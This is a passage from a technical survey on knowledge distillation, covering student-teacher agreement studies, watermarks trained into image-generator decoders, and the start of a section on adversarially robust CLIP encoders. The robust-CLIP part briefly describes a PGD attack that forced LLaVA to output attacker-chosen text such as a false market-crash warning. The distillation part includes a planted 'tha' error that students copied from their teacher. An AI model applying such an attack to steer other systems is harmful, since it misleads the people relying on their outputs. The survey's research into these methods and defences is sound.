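| IMDB | 5 | 90.8% | 0.052 |

The IMDB figures are less impressive than they look, because each review has only two possible answers. The single teacher was right on 79.4% of reviews and its student on 80.4%, so the two would have agreed on 68% of them even if their errors were unrelated.

Larger ensembles were easier for a single student network to match. Stanton and colleagues suggest this is because averaging several networks' outputs smooths the scores of unlikely classes.

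### Capacity, architecture and data

Even students the same size as their teacher failed to copy it fully, so limited capacity is not the only reason for the mismatch. Doubling the student's depth raised agreement with an ensemble by only 2 to 3 points. Switching from ResNets to VGG-16 networks didn't produce a close match either, and agreement on CIFAR-100 never exceeded 85%.

The training images were a more plausible explanation. Two networks can agree on every training image and still differ on others, so a student might need more or different images to learn what the teacher would do. Stanton and colleagues tried rotations, colour changes, artificial images and blends of two photographs. The blends gave the 86% figure at a temperature of 4, while ordinary flips and crops gave 84.5% at the same temperature. Adding random noise or photographs of house numbers made the students worse on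 every measure.

They also tested whether it matters that students usually learn from the images the teacher was trained on. They split the CIFAR-100 training set in half, trained teachers on one half, and distilled students on either half or both. Students distilled on the other half matched their teachers more closely than those distilled on the teacher's half, but were less accurate. The best agreement was again about 85%.

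In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025) used much more data, drawn from an artificial extension of CIFAR-10 with about six million images. Some students trained on 20 times as much data as the teacher. As the data grew, student-teacher agreement on training images and on test images converged to the same value, which was below 100% even when the student was larger than the teacher. The researchers warn that they had not tuned the training settings for these runs, so better training might have raised that value.

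### Training stops short of the teacher

Stanton and colleagues found that a student often doesn't match its teacher even on the training images, which leaves little reason to expect a match elsewhere. With 50,000 artificial images added, a ResNet-56 student agreed with a teacher with the same architecture on 95% of the training set. With rotations, vertical flips or colour changes, agreement on the altered training images fell to between 80% and 90%, and with all three combined it fell to 60%.

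The student needs the teacher's answers on varied inputs to match it on new ones, but this variety makes it harder to match the teacher on the training set. For instance, combining all three alterations gave better agreement on test images than some recipes with much better agreement in training.

They then tested whether longer training would help, using a smaller network, ResNet-20, again with an identical teacher and CIFAR-100. After 300 epochs (passes through the training data), the student agreed with the teacher on 78.95% of the training images. After 5,000 epochs, ten or more times the usual length, it reached 83.3%. Only about 2 percentage points of that gain came from the last 4,000 epochs. Adam, another standard training algorithm, gave lower agreement.

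The networks in these runs used a substitute for batch normalisation, a component that rescales activations using averages collected during training. Two networks with identical weights but different averages can give different answers, so a developer who copies a teacher that uses batch normalisation has to copy the averages as well as the weights.

### Where the student starts

The teacher's own parameters give the lowest possible distillation loss, so the ResNet-20 students had missed a solution that was known to exist. Stanton and colleagues next moved the starting point towards it:

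$$\theta_{\text{start}} = c\,\theta_{\text{teacher}} + (1-c)\,\theta_{\text{random}}$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all of a network's weights. At $c=0$ the student starts from random weights, as usual, and at $c=1$ it starts as a copy of the trained teacher. Students that started at $c=0.25$ or below still disagreed with the teacher on many training images after training. At $c=0.375$ and above, agreement was nearly 100%.

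Plots of the loss suggest why. The loss has many separate valleys, and training moves the student downhill into one of them. A student that starts 37.5% of the way to the teacher is already in the teacher's valley, but one that starts 25% of the way there descends into a different valley, where the loss is higher.

Sharing the teacher's *initial* weights, the random numbers from which its own training began, has no such effect. Over ten runs, students that started from these weights agreed with the teacher on 77.1% of test images, compared with 77.2% for students that started from fresh random weights. Average KL was 0.838 with shared weights and 0.836 with fresh ones. The only sign of an effect was inside the network, where CKA rose slightly, for example from 0.939 to 0.951 in the first of three stages. Lanzillotta and colleagues, using a different measure, found that sharing initial weights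 did not make the teacher's and student's features more alike.

The low agreement figures therefore describe students trained from scratch. A student that begins as a copy of its finished teacher, as in Li and Hoiem's experiments, starts in the teacher's valley, but the property loss could push it out. The interpolation experiment doesn't show how strong the property loss would have to be to do that, because its students were trained only to match their teachers.

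### Students exaggerate

Agreement and average KL measure the size of a mismatch but not its direction. In *On student-teacher deviations in distillation*, Nagarajan, Menon and colleagues (2023) compared teacher and student on each input. They plotted the probability $u$ that each model gave to the teacher's top class, using the scale $\log\frac{u}{1-u}$, which spreads out values close to 0 and 1. If the student matched the teacher exactly, every point would lie on the diagonal.

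In most of the more than 20 settings tested, students exaggerated the teacher's confidence. In all of the image settings, when the teacher was unsure of an answer, the student tended to be even less sure. In most of the language settings, when the teacher was confident, the student tended to be even more confident. The pattern appeared in self-distillation, and often on inputs used to train the student to match the teacher's probabilities.

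Their explanation starts from a known tendency of gradient descent, the standard training method, to learn the strongest patterns in the data first. In linear regression this can be worked out exactly. Let $s$ be the strength of a pattern, measured by how much the training data vary along it. After training for a time $t$, a model has learned a fraction $1-e^{-st}$ of the pattern. A student whose teacher stopped at time $t_0$ learns from that incomplete version, so the fractions multiply:

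$$\left(1-e^{-st}\right)\left(1-e^{-st_0}\right)$$

Suppose one pattern has strength 1 and another 0.1, and both models train for 3 units of time. The teacher learns 95% of the strong pattern and 26% of the weak one. The student learns 90% and 7%. The student therefore keeps nearly all of what the teacher learned about the strong pattern, but only about a quarter of what it learned about the weak one.

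If the weak patterns are mostly noise, losing them makes the student more accurate than its teacher. Nagarajan and colleagues argue from experiments that this bias causes both the exaggerated confidence and the gain in accuracy. Their proof of the bias covers only linear regression, but they observed the same bias in small neural networks. According to the formula, the student would match the teacher completely if it trained for long enough, which fits the slow rise in agreement over 5,000 epochs.

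### How much of the match comes from the teacher?

Mason-Williams and colleagues tried to separate what a student learns because of its teacher from what it would have learned anyway. The 2026 revision of their study covers 4,189 trained models for images, sound and text. The loss weights the teacher term by $\alpha$, set to 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9, and the label term by $1-\alpha$, with a temperature of 1.

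They compared each student with their two controls: a model trained only on labels, and a student trained on a uniform "teacher" that gives every class the same probability. Learning from the uniform teacher amounts to label smoothing, a standard method that moves a little probability from the right class to all the others to stop a model becoming overconfident.

The table gives results for one teacher per task, with students of the same architecture. Where there were three values of $\alpha$, it shows the best result for each column.

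| Task | Disagreement: labels only | Disagreement: uniform teacher | Disagreement: real teacher | Accuracy: uniform teacher | Accuracy: real teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 4.5% | 4.2% | 4.2% | 95.7% | 95.4% |
| TinyImageNet | 15.3% | 19.0% | 15.1% | 60.7% | 60.5% |
| TinyImageNet, teacher trained on altered images | 19.6% | 19.5% | 13.6% | 65.7% | 64.4% |
| Spoken commands | 14.4% | 12.5% | 11.4% | 89.2% | 88.7% |
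| City sounds | 19.2% | 18.7% | 18.0% | 80.8% | 79.6% |
| Shakespeare, next character | 24.6% | 24.2% | 18.2% | 57.8% | 58.3% |

On TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, the real teacher lowered disagreement by only 0.2 points. This teacher had practically memorised its training images. Its average loss on them was 0.0014, which corresponds to a probability of about 99.9% for the right class. Its outputs on those images were therefore almost the same as the labels and gave the student little extra information. When Mason-Williams and colleagues trained the teacher on heavily altered images instead, its loss rose to 0.67, or a typical probability of about 51%, and distillation from it lowered disagreement by about 6 points.

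A higher temperature might have helped with the memorising teacher. With very confident ResNet-56 teachers, Stanton and colleagues found that students of a three-network ensemble did better than students of a single network at temperature 4, but not at temperature 1. Mason-Williams and colleagues found that higher temperatures reduced transfer, but they tested this on ImageNet and Shakespeare, not on TinyImageNet. The nearly null result on TinyImageNet may therefore be due more to the temperature than to distillation itself.

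The accuracy results are harder to dismiss. In five of the six rows, the uniform teacher gave the more accurate student, so the gain in accuracy didn't depend on anything the real teacher had learned. In one exception, a ResNet-50 taught a smaller ResNet-18 on ImageNet, and the student reached 70.3% accuracy with the real teacher, 68.4% with the uniform one and 68.0% with labels alone.

### Students pick up mistakes faster than right answers

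Where students did become more like their teachers, Mason-Williams and colleagues asked on which inputs. Let $A_{\text{correct}}(M)$ be a model's agreement with the teacher on inputs the teacher gets right, and $A_{\text{incorrect}}(M)$ its agreement on inputs the teacher gets wrong. For a student $S$ and a control $B$,

$$\Delta_{\text{correct}} = A_{\text{correct}}(S) - A_{\text{correct}}(B)$$

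$$\Delta_{\text{incorrect}} = A_{\text{incorrect}}(S) - A_{\text{incorrect}}(B)$$

They call the transfer negatively asymmetric if $\Delta_{\text{incorrect}}$ is the larger of the two differences, meaning that distillation raises agreement more on the teacher's mistakes than on its right answers. This was the case whenever transfer was substantial. For the Shakespeare model, agreement rose by about 10 points on the teacher's mistakes and by just over 2 points on its right answers. The teacher is right on 57% of characters, so the overall rise is about 5.5 points, close to the 6-point gap in the table between the real teacher and the better control. On TinyImageNet, agreement on mistakes rose by about 12 points with the teacher trained on altered images, compared with 0.2 points with the memorising one.

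The imbalance was greater in larger students. Widening a Shakespeare student from 10% of the teacher's width to 100% multiplied the gain on right answers by about 2.4 and the gain on mistakes by more than 5. Raising the temperature shrank both gains but did not remove the imbalance. At temperature 1, a student half as wide as the teacher gained at most 1.85 points on right answers and 6.32 on mistakes. At temperature 4, it gained at most 0.11 points on right answers and 2.20 on mistakes.

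The loss itself offers an explanation. If the teacher gives a wrong class $k$ the probability $p_k$ and the student gives it $q_k$, the gradient on the student's logit at temperature 1 is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = (1-\alpha)\,q_k + \alpha\,(q_k - p_k) = q_k - \alpha\,p_k$$

This is zero when $q_k = \alpha p_k$. If the teacher gives a wrong character a probability of 60%, training with $\alpha = 0.9$ pushes the student's probability for that character towards 54%, whereas the labels alone would push it towards zero. When the teacher is right and confident, it pushes the student in the same direction as the labels, so it adds little.

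Some of the imbalance may also arise because any competent control already agrees with the teacher on most of the teacher's right answers. If that agreement is 90%, for example, $\Delta_{\text{correct}}$ can't exceed 10 points, while agreement on mistakes starts lower and can rise further. Comparing the two differences in raw points doesn't account for this.

Whether the imbalance is a fault depends on the developer's goal. A developer who wants an accurate student would prefer that it ignore the teacher's mistakes, but one who wants to preserve the teacher's behaviour has to count copied mistakes as successes, except where the teacher does something nobody wanted.

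Mason-Williams and colleagues trained a teacher on a copy of Shakespeare in which every "the" was changed to "tha". They then distilled students from it and counted each model's completions of "th".

| Model | "tha" | "the" |
|---|---|---|
| Altered teacher | 454 | 285 |
| Control, labels only | 106 | 665 |
| Student, $\alpha=0.1$ | 106 | 676 |
| Student, $\alpha=0.5$ | 199 | 583 |
| Student, $\alpha=0.9$ | 436 | 344 |

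(The control's 106 presumably come from words such as "that".) The student did not reproduce the planted error at the lowest weight, but at the highest weight it did so almost as often as the teacher.

### Habits that come with the answers

A teacher has behaviours that aren't obvious from its outputs on ordinary inputs. *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* tests several of these by comparing a distilled student with one trained independently.

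A student can partly inherit its teacher's insensitivity to colour changes. The researchers trained a ResNet-50 teacher on images with randomly altered brightness, contrast, saturation and hue, and distilled it into a ResNet-18 using only images with normal colours. They measured how often each model gave the same answer before and after a colour change. The teacher did so for 92.5% of images, an independent student trained without the teacher for 71.3%, and the student trained to match the teacher's probabilities for 82.1%. Students of a teacher without the colour training scored considerably lower than this distilled student, so most of the gain came from the colour-trained teacher.

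Distillation also passes on the teacher's weaknesses, though less strongly. The researchers made small changes to images, calculated from the teacher's weights, until the teacher misclassified them. These images also fooled an independent student 44.2% of the time and distilled students between 48% and 52% of the time. In a separate test, images designed to fool an unrelated network fooled distilled and independent students about equally. Distillation therefore passed on some of the teacher's specific weaknesses without making the students easier to fool in general.

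Distilled students also relied on parts of the image more similar to those the teacher used. In a test on faces, the teacher classified gender less accurately for one racial group, and the student picked up this imbalance even though its training data had been chosen to avoid it. Distillation improved the student's accuracy overall, but by less for that group.

These effects depend on the pair of models. Transfer was much weaker from transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, to convolutional networks. For example, images that fooled a transformer teacher fooled its distilled and independent students at similar rates.

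A linear classifier shows how a teacher's answers on ordinary inputs can determine its behaviour on other kinds of input. If its score is a weighted sum of $m$ input values plus a constant, it has $m+1$ unknowns. Labels indicate only which side of the boundary each example falls on, and many boundaries fit them. The teacher's exact scores for $m+1$ suitably varied examples determine every unknown, so a linear student that fits those scores matches the teacher on every possible input, including kinds absent from training. Deep networks have no such guarantee, but the scores still give some information about how far each example lies from the boundary.

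This may be why distillation sometimes has more effect on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, independent students agreed with the teacher at least 75% of the time, and distillation hardly changed this. On images reduced to their edges, some methods raised agreement from 12% to at least 30%. In another experiment, the teacher learned both plain and coloured digits, while the student trained only on plain ones. Distillation raised the overlap between the two models' decision regions from 0.91 to 0.93 on plain digits, and from 0.42 to 0.67 on coloured ones. Comparing the models only on familiar inputs would have missed most of what the student learned from its teacher.

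### Does a more faithful student perform better?

Stanton and colleagues found that whether closer agreement with the teacher makes a student more accurate depends on the teacher. With a single ResNet-56 as the teacher, more distillation data raised the student's agreement but lowered its accuracy, because the student had been slightly better than its teacher. With a three-network ensemble as the teacher, agreement and accuracy rose together. When the teacher is much better than anything the student could become alone, most of their disagreements are the student's mistakes; otherwise, some are improvements. Among students of ensembles, the most faithful was always the best calibrated, meaning that its confidence most closely matched how often it was right, though it was not always the most accurate.

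Small datasets make the teacher's advantage much larger. Lanzillotta and colleagues trained teachers on the full data and students on a fraction of it. On CIFAR-100 the accuracies, in percent, were:

| Share of data | Labels only | Gain from label smoothing | Gain from distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 12.4 | 0.5 | 9.8 |
| 10% | 35.4 | 0.4 | 25.5 |
| 20% | 53.2 | 0.5 | 16.7 |
| 40% | 65.7 | 0.6 | 8.8 |
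| 100% | 74.4 | 0.5 | 2.1 |

Label smoothing adds about half a point throughout, while distillation adds up to 25 points. We can therefore conclude less from the uniform teacher's success, because Mason-Williams and colleagues gave their students as much data as their teachers had. A teacher's information may be almost unnecessary when the student has all of the same data, but very valuable when the student has only a tenth of it.

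Lanzillotta and colleagues also found a strong correlation between the student's gains in accuracy and in agreement with the teacher, and they suggest that the agreement may drive the accuracy. But part of the correlation is arithmetic, since the two models agree whenever both are right. With 10% of the data, distillation raises the student's accuracy from 35.4% to 60.8%. If the teacher is right on about 74% of images, the minimum share that both get right rises from 10% to 35%. Comparison with a student distilled from a different teacher would help separate this effect from what the student learned from its own teacher, but they compared it with students trained on labels.

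The results differ for language models. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* covers students with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters from the Qwen and Llama families. On six sets of mathematics problems, the correlation between a student's performance and its agreement with the teacher ranged from −0.09 to −0.63, and was statistically significant on two of them. On eight sets of common-sense questions, it ranged from −0.32 to 0.21 and was never significant. Students also did no better when the wording of their written working was closer to the teacher's.

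These correlations pool students of different sizes, and size affects both performance and agreement, so they don't show what would happen if one particular student became more faithful. The same experiments also indicate that the teacher's information matters. Adding heavy random noise to a 3-billion-parameter teacher's logits reduced its 0.5-billion-parameter student's mathematics score from 55.9% to 5.9%.

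## How is a watermark trained into an image generator without visibly changing its images?

A digital watermark is a signal in an image that people don't notice but software can read. A company can use one to recognise pictures from its image generator, for example when they appear on a news site. The simplest method adds the watermark to each finished picture, but a company that publishes its generator can't make other people run that step.

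Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *The Stable Signature*, train the watermark into the generator, so every image it produces contains the watermark. *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025), a survey, calls this the most representative method of its kind. Training treats the watermark as a soft constraint and uses a perceptual loss to preserve the images' appearance.

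### Why only the decoder changes

Stable Signature is designed for latent diffusion models, which make a picture in two stages. First, a diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided by the user's prompt, until it has a latent, a compressed description of a picture. Then a second network, the decoder, turns the latent into pixels. In the generator that Fernandez and colleagues used, the latent for a 512 by 512 pixel picture is a 64 by 64 grid. A third network, the encoder, compresses existing photographs into latents.

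Only the decoder is trained. The teacher is the original decoder, and the student starts as a copy of it, which makes a close match much easier to reach. The diffusion model stays frozen, so the same prompt and starting noise give exactly the same latent as before. The latent determines what the picture shows and how it is laid out, and the student can only change how the latent is turned into pixels. In principle, the student could still badly damage the image at that stage, and the preservation loss is there to prevent this.

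The watermarked decoder also works with other tools that use the same latents. Fernandez and colleagues used it without further training to edit pictures, fill in missing areas and enlarge small images.

### The extractor and the message loss

The watermark is a 48-bit signature. Before changing the generator, Fernandez and colleagues train an extractor, a network that reads 48 bits from any image. They use an earlier method called HiDDeN, which trains two networks together. The first adds a faint pattern that encodes a random message in a photograph. The training program then crops, resizes or compresses the photograph, and the second network, the extractor, has to recover the message. Training takes about a day on eight GPUs. The researchers then discard the first network and freeze the extractor.

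The watermark's resistance to editing comes from this phase, because the decoder's own training includes no edited images. In a smaller test with 16-bit messages, only 50% of bits were correct after JPEG compression when the extractor had never trained on compressed images, which is no better than guessing. Training the extractor with simulated edits raised this to 90%. Cropping did no harm in either case.

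For each bit, the extractor gives a raw score $s_i$, which is positive for a 1 and negative for a 0. The message loss compares these scores with the signature $m$:

$$L_{\text{m}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{48} \big[ m_i \log \sigma(s_i) + (1-m_i)\log(1-\sigma(s_i)) \big], \qquad \sigma(s) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

If a bit of the signature is 1, a score of 2 adds 0.13 to the loss and a score of −2 adds 2.13. Minimizing the message loss therefore changes the decoder until the extractor's scores have the correct signs and are well away from zero.

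### Training, step by step

Each training step works as follows:

1. The frozen encoder compresses a batch of four images into latents.
2. The original decoder turns each latent into an unmarked picture.
3. The student decodes the same latent.
4. The extractor reads the student's picture, which gives the message loss.
5. The Watson-VGG loss, a perceptual loss that tolerates changes where people are least likely to see them, compares the student's picture with the original decoder's.
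6. The training algorithm adjusts the student's parameters to reduce the total:

$$L = L_{\text{m}} + \lambda_{\text{i}} L_{\text{i}}$$

where $L_{\text{i}}$ is the Watson-VGG loss. After 100 such steps the decoder is finished. It has seen 400 images, and training has taken about a minute on one GPU.

Step 5 uses the original decoder's picture as the target, although the photograph is also available. *ALIEN* (2026), a later method with a similar loss, explains that compressing and decoding a photograph already loses some detail. A student that had to match the photograph would be penalised for the teacher's own errors.

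The 2023 paper gives the default weight $\lambda_{\text{i}}$ as 2.0. But *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (Fernandez, 2025), a doctoral thesis with a revised account of the same experiments, gives it as 0.2. The smaller value is probably right, because the thesis's results at that weight are close to the main results in both publications.

### How many bits have to match?

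To test a picture, the company runs the extractor and counts how many of the 48 bits match its signature. On an unmarked picture, each bit should match with a probability of one half, like a coin toss. The chance of at least $\tau$ matches is then

$$P(\tau) = \frac{1}{2^{48}} \sum_{j=\tau}^{48} \binom{48}{j}$$

Of the roughly 281 trillion possible 48-bit strings, 87,825,941 match a given signature in at least 41 bits. An unmarked picture therefore has about a 3 in 10 million chance of passing a 41-bit threshold. At 40 bits the chance is 1.7 in a million, so 41 is the lowest threshold that keeps the false alarm rate below one in a million.

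A company can also give each customer a decoder with a different signature, to trace who made a picture. With 1,000 customers, an unmarked picture has 1,000 chances of an accidental match, so the threshold has to rise to 44 matching bits to keep false alarms below the same limit.

This arithmetic assumes that the extractor's bits behave like fair, independent coin tosses on ordinary images. At first, one bit came out as 1 on about 95% of images. Fernandez and colleagues added a final layer to the extractor that removes most of the bias and the correlations between bits, though the most biased bit still came out as 1 about 68% of the time. They then checked the formula on 1.4 million ordinary photographs with ten signatures. The false alarm rate closely matched the prediction, and was slightly lower than predicted at the strictest thresholds.

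The table shows how many generated images were detected at a threshold of 44 bits, which allows one false alarm per billion unmarked images.

| Edit | Bits correct | Pictures detected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% |
| Crop to 10% of the picture | 95% | 84% |
| Crop to 50%, brighten and compress | 92% | 65% |

Losing a few bits can make the watermark undetectable in many pictures. After the combined edit, pictures still match 44.2 bits on average, but that is so close to the detection threshold that about a third of them fall below it. Pictures with large plain areas are the hardest to watermark, and the watermark can't be read at all in a crop that contains only blue sky.

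For comparison, the best detector the researchers knew of that works without a watermark found about half of generated images and wrongly flagged around one ordinary image in 100. Tracing an image to the customer who generated it is harder than detecting that it was generated. The researchers estimate that the company could pick the right customer out of 100,000 for 98% of unedited images and 40% of those with the combined edit.

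People make all of these edits for ordinary reasons. Fernandez notes that later work deliberately removed the watermark without much loss of image quality.

### How much do the pictures change?

Fernandez and colleagues measured preservation in three ways. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) is the mean squared difference between two pictures' pixels on a logarithmic scale, in decibels:

$$\text{PSNR} = -10 \log_{10} \text{MSE}$$

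with pixel values between 0 and 1. Higher is closer. At 30 dB the mean squared error is 0.001, so a typical pixel is off by about 3% of the brightness range, or 8 levels out of 255. SSIM, the older measure based on small patches, is 1 for identical pictures.

The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares two sets of pictures. It passes them all through an image classifier and compares the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of the classifier's features:

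$$\text{FID} = \|\mu_1 - \mu_2\|^2 + \text{Tr}\big(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big)$$

Lower is better. One set is the generator's pictures and the other is a collection of real photographs.

| Task | PSNR (dB) | SSIM | FID | Change in FID from original decoder | Bits correct, unedited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures from text | 30.0 | 0.89 | 19.6 | −0.3 | 99% |
| Editing | 31.2 | 0.92 | 15.0 | −0.3 | 99% |
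| Filling in, whole picture decoded | 31.1 | 0.91 | 16.8 | +0.6 | 99% |
| Filling in, only the gap replaced | 37.8 | 0.98 | 9.0 | +0.1 | 89% |
| Enlarging | 34.0 | 0.94 | 11.6 | 0.0 | 98% |

PSNR and SSIM measure fidelity by comparing the student's image with the one the teacher makes from the same latent. A PSNR of 30 dB is rather low for watermarking. Fernandez and colleagues think this matters little, because users never see the unmarked version and only need an image without visible flaws. Judging from examples, they find the difference very hard to see, even for a trained eye. The student learned to put the watermark in textured areas, where it is hard to notice, and not in plain backgrounds.

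FID corresponds to accuracy in a classifier. It measures how closely the pictures as a group resemble photographs, without comparing a student's picture with its teacher's. If a generator's pictures were swapped among the prompts, its FID would stay the same. The small changes in the table therefore show that overall quality held up, but they don't show that each picture stayed the same.

FID can also miss a loss of quality. In *WARP*, Abud, Yakushev and colleagues (2026) generated 5,000 pictures with and without each of six watermarks that act during generation. FID was 23.29 with Stable Signature, which fine-tunes the decoder, and 23.49 without it. But the average score on CLIP-IQA, a learned measure of picture quality that doesn't need an original for comparison, fell by 4.24% of the range of scores among the unmarked pictures. For the other five methods, which don't change the decoder,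 the change was between −0.39% and +0.89%. Abud and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning the decoder may cause subtle shifts that FID doesn't capture, though they consider the loss of quality negligible for all six methods.

Like any pixel distance, PSNR can be a poor measure of how good an image looks. Fernandez and colleagues trained decoders with different preservation losses, weighted to give about the same bit accuracy. The Watson-VGG loss gave the best-looking images, and LPIPS came close. Squared error gave blurry images with more visible flaws, even though their PSNR was higher.

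Fernandez calls the method's intrusiveness its biggest drawback. A company has to recheck image quality for every generator it changes, whereas a separate watermarking program works with any generator.

### Moving the balance

Fernandez trained decoders with different preservation weights and measured the bits recovered after the combined crop, brightening and compression:

| Preservation weight | PSNR (dB) | Bits correct after combined edit |
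|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 31.4 | 85% |
| 0.4 | 30.6 | 88% |
| 0.2 | 29.7 | 90% |
| 0.1 | 28.5 | 92% |
| 0.05 | 26.8 | 94% |

From the top row of the table to the bottom, the mean squared error nearly triples and bit accuracy rises by nine points. If errors in different bits were independent, that gain would raise the share of edited pictures that reach the 41-bit detection threshold from about 57% at a weight of 0.8 to about 99% at 0.05. Visible flaws become a problem at around 25 dB, and the most detectable setting in the table is close to that limit.

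The extractor also affects the balance between image quality and bit accuracy. In a smaller experiment, Fernandez varied how strongly the discarded network marked images while the extractor was learning. With a very faint pattern, the resulting decoder had a PSNR of 27.8 dB, and 69% of bits were correct after the combined edit. A pattern four times as strong improved both, to 30.8 dB and 82%. Quadrupling the strength again raised bit accuracy to 86% but lowered PSNR to 27.9 dB. An extractor trained only on faint marks easily misreads edited images, while training it only on heavy marks forces the decoder to make heavy marks too.

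### Learning from pictures that already have the watermark

In Stable Signature, the two losses pull in different directions, because the teacher's pictures have no watermark. Rebuffi, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Watermark in the Latent Space of Generative Models*, remove much of this conflict by changing what the student imitates. They first train a separate network that adds a watermark to the latent $z$, giving $z_w$. The original decoder $D_o$ turns $z_w$ into a watermarked picture, and the student $D$ learns to produce that picture from the unmarked latent:

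$$L = L_{\text{rec}}\big(D_o(z_w),\, D(z)\big) + \lambda_w L_{\text{m}}$$

Here the weight $\lambda_w$ applies to the message loss, so raising it reduces the relative weight of preservation. For comparison, the same decoder was also trained with Stable Signature's target, the unmarked picture $D_o(z)$. Messages were 64 bits long, and the combined edit consisted of compression, a crop and halved brightness. Without a watermark, the generator's FID was 10.66.

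| Target | $\lambda_w$ | FID | Bits correct, unedited | Bits correct, combined edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate watermarking network, no distillation | – | 11.42 | 99.8% | 84.3% |
| Watermarked picture | 0 | 11.34 | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| Watermarked picture | 0.1 | 11.48 | 100.0% | 91.3% |
| Watermarked picture | 0.5 | 13.42 | 100.0% | 69.8% |
| Unmarked picture | 0.1 | 11.39 | 100.0% | 73.2% |
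| Unmarked picture | 0.5 | 12.09 | 100.0% | 77.7% |
| Unmarked picture | 1.0 | 14.14 | 100.0% | 58.6% |

With a watermarked target, imitation alone passes on nearly all of the watermark, and adding a message loss with a small weight makes the watermark more robust than that of the network it came from. With either target, sacrificing image quality by increasing this weight improves robustness only up to a point. Beyond that, the pictures get worse and the watermark becomes more fragile. Rebuffi and colleagues suggest that the decoder then overfits to unedited pictures, on which its score is already perfect.

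The least visible watermark was also the hardest to distil. A network that marked pixels changed images much less than the one that marked latents, with a PSNR of 43.5 dB against 31.1 dB. When the decoder was trained to imitate the pixel network's images without a message loss, bit accuracy averaged over all edits was 51%, close to guessing. A strong message loss raised this to 93% but also raised FID to 17.08. Rebuffi and colleagues think the decoder lacks the capacity to reproduce such fine patterns.

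They also trained the watermark into the diffusion model and left the decoder unchanged. This gave a better FID than the watermarked decoder (10.90 against 11.48) but slightly lower average bit accuracy (94.8% against 96.8%). The latents are no longer fixed, so the content of a picture can change. The pictures stayed visually similar to the original generator's when they used the retrained model only for the last five steps.

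Video generators also have decoders, and *Video Signature* (2025) trains one to put a message in every frame, with an extra loss to preserve the relation between frames. *VIDSTAMP* (2025) points out that a decoder fine-tuned only on still images can produce poorer video because its training doesn't include motion. *VIDSTAMP* therefore adds a second stage of training on videos from the same generator. *An Efficient and Effective Watermarking Scheme* (2026) limits the change further by fine-tuning only the decoder's last layers.

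### Marking the starting noise

Many newer methods avoid training the generator. They hide the message in the random noise the diffusion model starts from. To read it, the company runs the diffusion process backwards to estimate the noise that produced the picture. *Guidance Watermarking for Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that this takes several diffusion steps, while an extractor needs a single pass.

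The estimate can also be fragile. *GaussMarker* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that rotating a picture by 3 degrees cut detection from 100% to 64% for Gaussian Shading, a leading method of this type. GaussMarker puts a second mark in the noise's frequencies and trains a small network to repair the estimate after rotation or cropping. *CLaW* (2026) tested watermarking methods on two recent generators, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1, and found that GaussMarker detected watermarks perfectly on both. RingID, an older method, worked moderately well on Stable Diffusion 3.5 but was no better than guessing on FLUX.1.

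Changing the noise changes the picture, even though the generator's parameters stay the same. There is no unmarked original to compare with, so researchers rely on FID and on the CLIP score, which measures how well a picture fits its prompt. *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access* (2026) reports that both were comparable to the unmarked generator's over 10,000 pictures. Results for the same method can differ widely between studies. Abud and colleagues found that Gaussian Shading left FID almost unchanged, while *Luminark* (2026) found that it nearly doubled FID on a different generator. Luminark's own method, which steers the picture during generation, sometimes adds objects to the scene to carry the watermark.

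Gesny and Giboulot (2026), in *Secure Seed-Based Multi-bit Watermarking for Diffusion Models from First Principles*, argue that such comparisons measure the wrong thing. They hold the company that built the generator responsible for its quality, and the watermark's designer responsible for preserving the generator's original behaviour. They note that Gaussian Shading confines each user to a fixed part of the possible starting noise. The noise has the right distribution when averaged over all users, but an individual user may get only poor pictures. Other researchers observed less variety in Gaussian Shading's pictures but no effect on FID.

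One proposed measure of fidelity is the KL divergence from the ordinary noise distribution to the watermarked one, calculated separately for each key and message. A scheme that never uses some of the noise does very badly on this measure, because the divergence is infinite when the watermarked distribution gives zero probability to noise that the ordinary one allows.

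## Can an image encoder be made robust while other systems go on using it?

Adding a new property such as robustness, which here means resistance to small, deliberate changes to the input, is harder for an image encoder than for the watermarked decoder. Other programs use the encoder's embeddings and may work less well if those embeddings change slightly, while the people who view the decoder's pictures tolerate small differences.

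An attacker who has a network's parameters can calculate such changes by projected gradient descent (PGD). This method calculates how the network's error depends on each pixel, moves every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the error, trims the total change to a set limit, and repeats. The resulting image can look identical to the original but produce a completely different output.

Many systems use CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in 2021. It has an image encoder and a text encoder, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images so that an image and a matching text get embeddings that point in similar directions. To classify a photograph, a program embeds phrases such as "a photo of a cat" and picks the one whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the photograph's. This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no training on those particular classes. CLIP's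 image encoder also supplies the visual input to LLaVA, a language model that answers questions about images.

Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, attacked LLaVA by changing each colour value in a photograph by at most 2 of its 255 levels. They tried to make it output six texts of their choice, including "Sell your stocks. Financial markets are crashing". The attack succeeded in all 150 attempts with 10,000 PGD steps, but only 59.3% of the time with 500, so a weak attack can make a system look safer than it is.

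FARE fine-tunes a copy of CLIP's image encoder with robustness as a soft constraint. LipSim, a robust version of the image-similarity measure DreamSim, instead builds robustness into a new network as a hard constraint.

### Why training on labels distorts the encoder

The standard defence is adversarial training. At each step, the training program attacks the current network and then adjusts the network to do better on the attacked images. TeCoA, an earlier method for CLIP, does this with the labels of ImageNet. If $\phi$ is the image encoder, $\psi$ the text encoder and $t_k$ the phrase for class $k$, the loss for an attacked image $z$ of class $y$ is

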